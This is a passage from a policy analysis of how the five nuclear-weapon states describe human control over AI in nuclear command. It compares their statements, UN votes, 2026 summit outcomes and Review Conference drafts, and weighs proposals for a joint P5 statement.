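"The field of nuclear weapons" covers more than decisions to use them, and "on an ongoing basis" presumably includes peacetime. "Judgment" is arguably a more demanding word than any in the 2022 commitment, because a person who approves a recommendation without thinking about it has not exercised judgment. But Russia does not promise human judgment at every critical step. As long as people were decisive overall, it could say it had kept its word even if software had produced and filtered all the information they had.

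The English translations also differ. *Messages from Moscow* has "strict control", while the machine translation quoted by the Arms Control Association has "strict oversight", possibly because the Russian word *kontrol'* can mean either. The difference matters because a leader can oversee a system without directing it.

Russia used "involvement" and "judgment" in this report even though it had objected to UN phrases built on the same words. The most likely explanation is that Russia is willing to describe its own practice in these terms but does not want other states to judge it by them. Its reported opposition to the AI language in the Review Conference drafts is consistent with this explanation. According to *Messages from Moscow*, Russia also made clear in its national report that it would not pursue risk-reduction measures through the group of nuclear-weapon states, because it thinks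 such measures cannot work in the current security environment.

In a December 2024 interview quoted by Su and colleagues, General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based strategic missile forces, said that "replacing a human is currently impractical" in a decision to use nuclear weapons, because the forces had not fully studied the AI they were introducing even for some routine operations. "Currently" suggests that he objects to the state of the technology and might change his view as it improves. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 makes the quality of warning especially important. It allows the president to authorise nuclear use on "the receipt of reliable data" about a ballistic missile attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Somebody has to judge whether the data are reliable, and none of the Russian statements on human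 control explains how much of that judgment software may make.

### Perimeter as a hard case

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is a Soviet system for ordering retaliation after a surprise attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off. In the usual account, the leaders would activate it during a crisis. If communication with them then stopped and sensors detected nuclear explosions, it could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on whether a small crew in a bunker would make the final decision to launch. Russia has published too little to settle this, and neither of its UN papers on military AI mentions Perimeter.

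The general idea fits the history in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*. Saltini writes that both superpowers learned the limits of automation from false alarms, and that automated command generally seemed viable only if the human decision-makers were physically unable to act. She also found that some Russian experts saw a possible use for AI in sending launch orders semi-automatically.

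If a crew makes the last decision, a human is in the loop, although that person cannot reach the leadership and has to rely on the sensors. Without a crew, the last human act would be the leader's activation of the system, perhaps hours before the launch. A government could argue that this satisfied the words Biden and Xi used, because the leader had decided in advance to launch if an attack took place. Russia's UN reply would probably also allow a system without a crew, if engineers had tested it and a higher-level system could switch it off. The 2022 commitment would not allow it, because the finding that an attack had happened is plainly critical to the launch, and no person would control that finding.

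Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing, raises a similar problem after launch. A president could order it to sail, but if it then navigated by itself while out of contact, nobody could recall it or check its target.

### The texts compared

None of these texts is legally binding. "Commits" in the table means only that a government has stated a policy in public.

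| Text | Whom it commits | Actions covered | Informing a decision | Executing a decision | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 commitment | France, United Kingdom, United States | All critical actions connected with nuclear use | Included | Included | Joint working paper for the Review Conference |
| Biden–Xi affirmation, 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Published accounts of a leaders' meeting |
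| Chinese white paper, 2025 | China, in words addressed to all states | "All relevant weapons systems" | Not mentioned | Probably, as control of the weapon | Government policy paper |
| Russian reply to the UN, probably 2025 | Russia | Operation of weapons and equipment with AI | Recommended as a use for AI | Included, but control need not be direct | National submission |
| Russian report, 2026 | Russia | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified | Not specified | National report to the Review Conference |

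These texts make Saltini's findings partly out of date. China has now spoken officially about human control over nuclear use. As late as October 2025, Su and colleagues wrote that Russia had not taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, but Russia's 2026 report partly sets one out. All five governments have now said officially that people make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini's doubt about how far they mean the same thing by human control still applies to the stages before and after that decision.

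### The leaders' meetings of 2026

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI again at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Both governments issued statements, though China's was a single page with few details. It is unclear from the report whether the AI channel covers military systems. An AI warning system misreading a missile test would ordinarily count as an AI-related incident, but the two governments may have had civilian accidents or cyberattacks in mind.

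Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report that carries these quotations, includes no confirmation from China, so this is an American account until China publishes its own.

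If the account is accurate, the new understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it covers all major military operations, which would surely include any use of nuclear weapons. But the wording is weaker, since Bessent spoke of human involvement, and a person can be involved in a decision that "SI makes" without controlling it. He also alternated between "any" military decisions and "major" actions, so it is unclear whether the understanding would cover an intelligence system whose findings later reach a leader.

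On the same day in Shenzhen, Xi and Trump also met Putin, and the three issued a declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The last of its four short points repeats the central sentence of the five leaders' 2022 statement on nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI or set out an agenda, and Britain and France are not part of it.

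A regular dialogue among China, Russia and the United States would still be a change. China and the United States last held arms control talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. Xi may have dropped the condition or just not repeated it that day. Trump told Fox News the same morning that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for an end to its build-up, which suggests that China still demands American cuts.

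## The case for a joint P5 statement on AI

All five governments now say that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have said it separately or in smaller groups. Several governments and research groups have asked for more, though they don't all want the same text.

### Who has asked for what

In May 2024, Paul Dean of the US State Department asked China and Russia to match the Western commitment on human control, which he called "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" (Thubron, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*). Separate declarations by the two countries would have satisfied this request, so Dean was not necessarily asking for a statement signed by all five. China and Russia have since partly met the request, but neither has promised human control over the steps that inform a decision.

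In a February 2025 brief, the Strategic Foresight Group and the Future of Life Institute proposed joint political declarations by the P5 as the foundation for a wider framework and eventually a global agreement. They wrote that declarations "are not enough" and that the five should also hold regular technical meetings, with their senior leaders meeting at least once every two years.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has promoted a statement on a different subject, fail-safe reviews. Its September 2026 article, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well a country's nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Past reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely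 as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. NTI argues that AI may undermine both assumptions. Commercial firms develop the technology, the builders of the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

An appeal on NTI's website, listed with the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability*, urged the P5 to consider issuing a joint statement at the 2026 Review Conference in support of fail-safe reviews. Each country would examine its own systems, so the reviews would require no negotiation, treaty or verification. The P5 had already promised in January 2022 to strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, and the new statement would mainly have named one way to do so.

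### The unofficial expert dialogue

The proposal for joint declarations came out of the Normandy P5 Initiative, a series of meetings on nuclear risk among non-government experts from the five countries. The Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) launched it in 2021, inspired by a 2019 peace manifesto from Nobel Peace laureates and other thinkers. At a round table in Geneva in December 2023, the experts spent one session on AI in nuclear command. The convenors then chose that topic for the Initiative's work in 2024.

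The experts met online on 24 June 2024. In their summary, GCSP and its co-convenor wrote that a joint declaration on human responsibility for nuclear decisions "ought to be achievable", because the five had already made such statements "individually or as the P3" (France, Britain and the United States). This claim was premature, since China and Russia made their statements later, but the argument is better supported now.

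According to the summary, a declaration could succeed if governments "compartmentalised" the issue. That is hard to reconcile with the view of many of the experts that nobody could usefully discuss AI in nuclear command apart from cyber and space threats. At the UN a year later, Russia argued much the same as these experts.

The last of these meetings took place in Geneva on 5–6 December 2024. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), the experts concluded that neural networks are unpredictable and that armed forces should not use them at all, especially in nuclear systems. They were more tolerant of software that follows fixed rules, provided its users could compare the results with other sources. The governments are unlikely to agree to give up neural networks, because computer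 vision and large language models are built on them. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to its mission, in a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association.

The experts' more modest practical suggestions included fail-safe reviews and audits in each country, common testing standards, AI terms in the P5 glossary and a quick way to make contact if an AI system malfunctioned. They also wanted the official P5 Process to assign the subject to its own "recently established experts track".

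Both 2024 summaries are the convenors' accounts and carry a warning that they are not consensus documents. The participants could not commit their governments, and in December they expressed "several conflicting views". The Future of Life Institute helped to fund both meetings and then co-wrote the February 2025 brief. The summaries and the brief are therefore closer to one project's position than to three independent endorsements.

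### How the five voted at the UN

In 2025, Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which gave the five a chance to support human control in a UN text. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, including China's. France, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, along with Israel, North Korea and three others, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

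In the non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands continued "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those with AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble takes note of statements on human control by China, the United States, Britain and France, and urges "other similar explicit declarations". None of these four states voted for the resolution.

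Speaking for all three Western governments, France objected in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. It then repeated the 2022 commitment in full, including the word "informing". A joint P5 statement could meet the objection about benefits by including a sentence on them. Some governments friendlier to the resolution had similar reservations. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities, and Switzerland voted in favour but wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

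Russia's objections would be harder to meet. Its delegate called the initiative premature because states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Until they do, the delegate said, "any declarations or commitments" will be speculative. That objection would apply equally to a P5 statement and a UN resolution. Russia also wanted to discuss AI together with other strategic stability issues, mainly among nuclear-armed states.

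China's reasons are less clear. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, write that its reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states, but the Western and Russian explanations differed considerably. They also suggest that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct, even non-binding ones. This would explain why governments that readily affirm human control in their own statements would not let others demand it of them.

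American interest in joint texts also seems to have faded since Dean's request. On 3 November 2025 the US delegate told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was Chinese and Russian conduct, "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", according to the UN transcript, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime". The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026.

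### The Review Conference drafts

The 2026 Review Conference considered a text that was easier for the P5 to accept because it would have called for human control without demanding it. Several states wanted stronger language on AI in nuclear command than the first draft contained. The conference president's second draft, circulated on 13 May, therefore added a reference to "the risks related to nuclear weapons and emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

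*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) describes the support for human control as unusually broad. Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, all endorsed some version of the language. Russia called it unnecessary.

Sethi and Samudra conclude from the wording's removal that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. The evidence is thin, because InDepthNews found that only Russia had opposed the wording, and the three Western governments had repeated their own broader promise seven months earlier. But the other four may have been content to let Russia object. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five worked together to remove commitments to more specific action on the number and role of their nuclear weapons.

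The conference president said a sentence about Iran was a very important reason for the impasse, which AI did not cause. The occasion NTI had in mind for a joint statement has passed. The next Review Conference is in 2031, and its first preparatory meeting is in 2028.

### Does the argument for a joint statement hold?

The case for a joint statement depends on the claims that all five states already accept some human control, that a common text would add something to their separate statements, and that the P5 Process is a suitable place to agree on it.

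The public record supports the claim about human control, but only for the decision to use nuclear weapons. The five states mean different things by control at earlier and later stages. A joint sentence might hide those differences, but the five could still agree on the part they share. Their January 2022 statement refers to "unauthorized or unintended use" without defining either term. A more serious danger is that the Western governments might sign a sentence about the decision alone and later treat it as their standard, in place of their own wider 2022 commitment. They could guard against this by adding that the joint text does not replace any national commitment.

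It is hard to show that a joint statement would add assurance. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they could not tell from outside whether a person or a program had classified a radar signal, and a government could change the program after they left. The P5 leaders' statement of January 2022 was no easier to verify, and Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months later. A joint statement makes more sense as a basis for further work. Officials from each state could ask the other four how they put it into practice, which would improve on the formal presentations that have filled most of their sessions on doctrine. Officers within each country could also cite it when opposing a proposal to automate too much.

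Some governments may gain from not promising anything. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. If a machine will carry out the threat automatically, the leader can no longer back down, and the other side has more reason to take it seriously.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries such as Britain with a nuclear attack if they came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. Survey answers are a weak guide to what a government would do in a real crisis, but the result suggests why a state might want to keep the option of automating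 its threats. It also suggests why the other states should want a pledge against doing so. An automated threat works only if the target knows about it, so a state that had signed the statement would have to break its word in public to make one.

The P5 Process is an obvious venue because its members are the five states whose agreement is needed. Russia also holds that such talks belong mainly among states with nuclear weapons, which favours a small forum. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons too. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points to the conflict of May 2025, when India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Both countries abstained on the UN resolution. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan complained that the resolution left out AI risks beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed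 states run their command systems and what they disclose about them. The five could sign first and invite the others to endorse the text later, though India, which rejects the NPT's terms, might not want to endorse a text from a group defined by that treaty.

Talks among fewer states may also be quicker. Biden and Xi needed only each other's consent in 2024, and the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed in November 2026 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. By contrast, China told the Review Conference in April that it had "no interest" in the multilateral strategic stability talks that Washington had proposed, and the Arms Control Association could not see how those talks would differ from the P5 Process. Russia has said it will not pursue risk reduction through the group of nuclear-weapon states.

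A statement by China, Russia and the United States therefore looks more likely than one by all five states. It would also achieve most of what a five-way statement would add, because Britain and France have already promised more than a short joint text would contain. If the three agreed on a sentence, France could propose during its turn as chair of the P5 Process that all five adopt it.

### A short statement and a longer one

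The shortest useful statement would be a single sentence in which the five promise that a human will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They would then have to choose between ruling out AI and ruling out all automation. Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" here to mean systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow pre-programmed rules. Under that definition, a promise to keep AI out of the decision might not affect an older system such as Russia's Perimeter. At the Review Conference, Cambodia instead said that states cannot delegate the decision to an automated system, which would cover both kinds. Russia would probably find a statement limited to AI easier to sign.

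A longer statement could add some or all of the other elements in the table.

| Element | Who proposes it | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision on nuclear use | GCSP and the Strategic Foresight Group; the Future of Life Institute; the United States, as matching statements | All five would be bound politically by the same words, but no equipment or procedure would have to change |
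| Fail-safe reviews | NTI; experts at the December 2024 round table | Each state would check its own systems, possibly including software used in warning and intelligence |
| Shared definitions | Experts at the December 2024 round table | Governments could compare what they mean by "control" |
| Testing standards | Experts at the December 2024 round table; the Future of Life Institute | Developers in all five countries would have a common minimum to meet |
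| Notification of AI incidents | Experts at the December 2024 round table, as a crisis channel | A state could tell the others that its software had malfunctioned before they reacted |
| No cyberattacks on NC3 | No direct proposal from the round table; the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit "offensive AI capabilities" is the closest | States would give up a military option |

Definitions may be the best place to start. Russia insists on agreed terms before any commitments, so it could hardly call work on definitions premature. The December experts also thought that work on the glossary would help start a dialogue. It would probably be slow, as earlier work on the glossary was, but the five states could begin without first agreeing on a statement.

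Testing standards seem more sensitive because governments keep their command systems secret. Perry World House argues that the commercial origins of AI help with this problem. Some standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing a classified programme. But these standards and practices would not solve the shortage of real data to test against.

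Governments would be least willing to provide notification in a crisis, when it would be most valuable. A state that reported a fault in its warning software would be telling an adversary that it might not see an attack coming. It might still report the fault if it had raised its forces' alert level as a result and needed to explain why. The channel for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed to set up in September 2026 could be a model if it turns out to cover military systems.

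The December experts asked each country to defend its systems against hacking, jamming and false signals, but did not ask for a promise to leave the others' systems alone. Such a promise would be difficult to keep and to check. An intruder who only wants to read messages on a command network needs much the same access as one who plans to disable it, and the victim may not be able to tell the difference. The five would therefore have to give up some spying too, or accept a pledge that covers only disruption, which they could easily suspect each other of breaking. Where conventional and nuclear forces share networks, the five would also have to decide which networks are off limits. And the pledge would not bind the non-state groups that, according to the appeal on NTI's website, can now launch cyberattacks capable of disrupting nuclear command and early warning.
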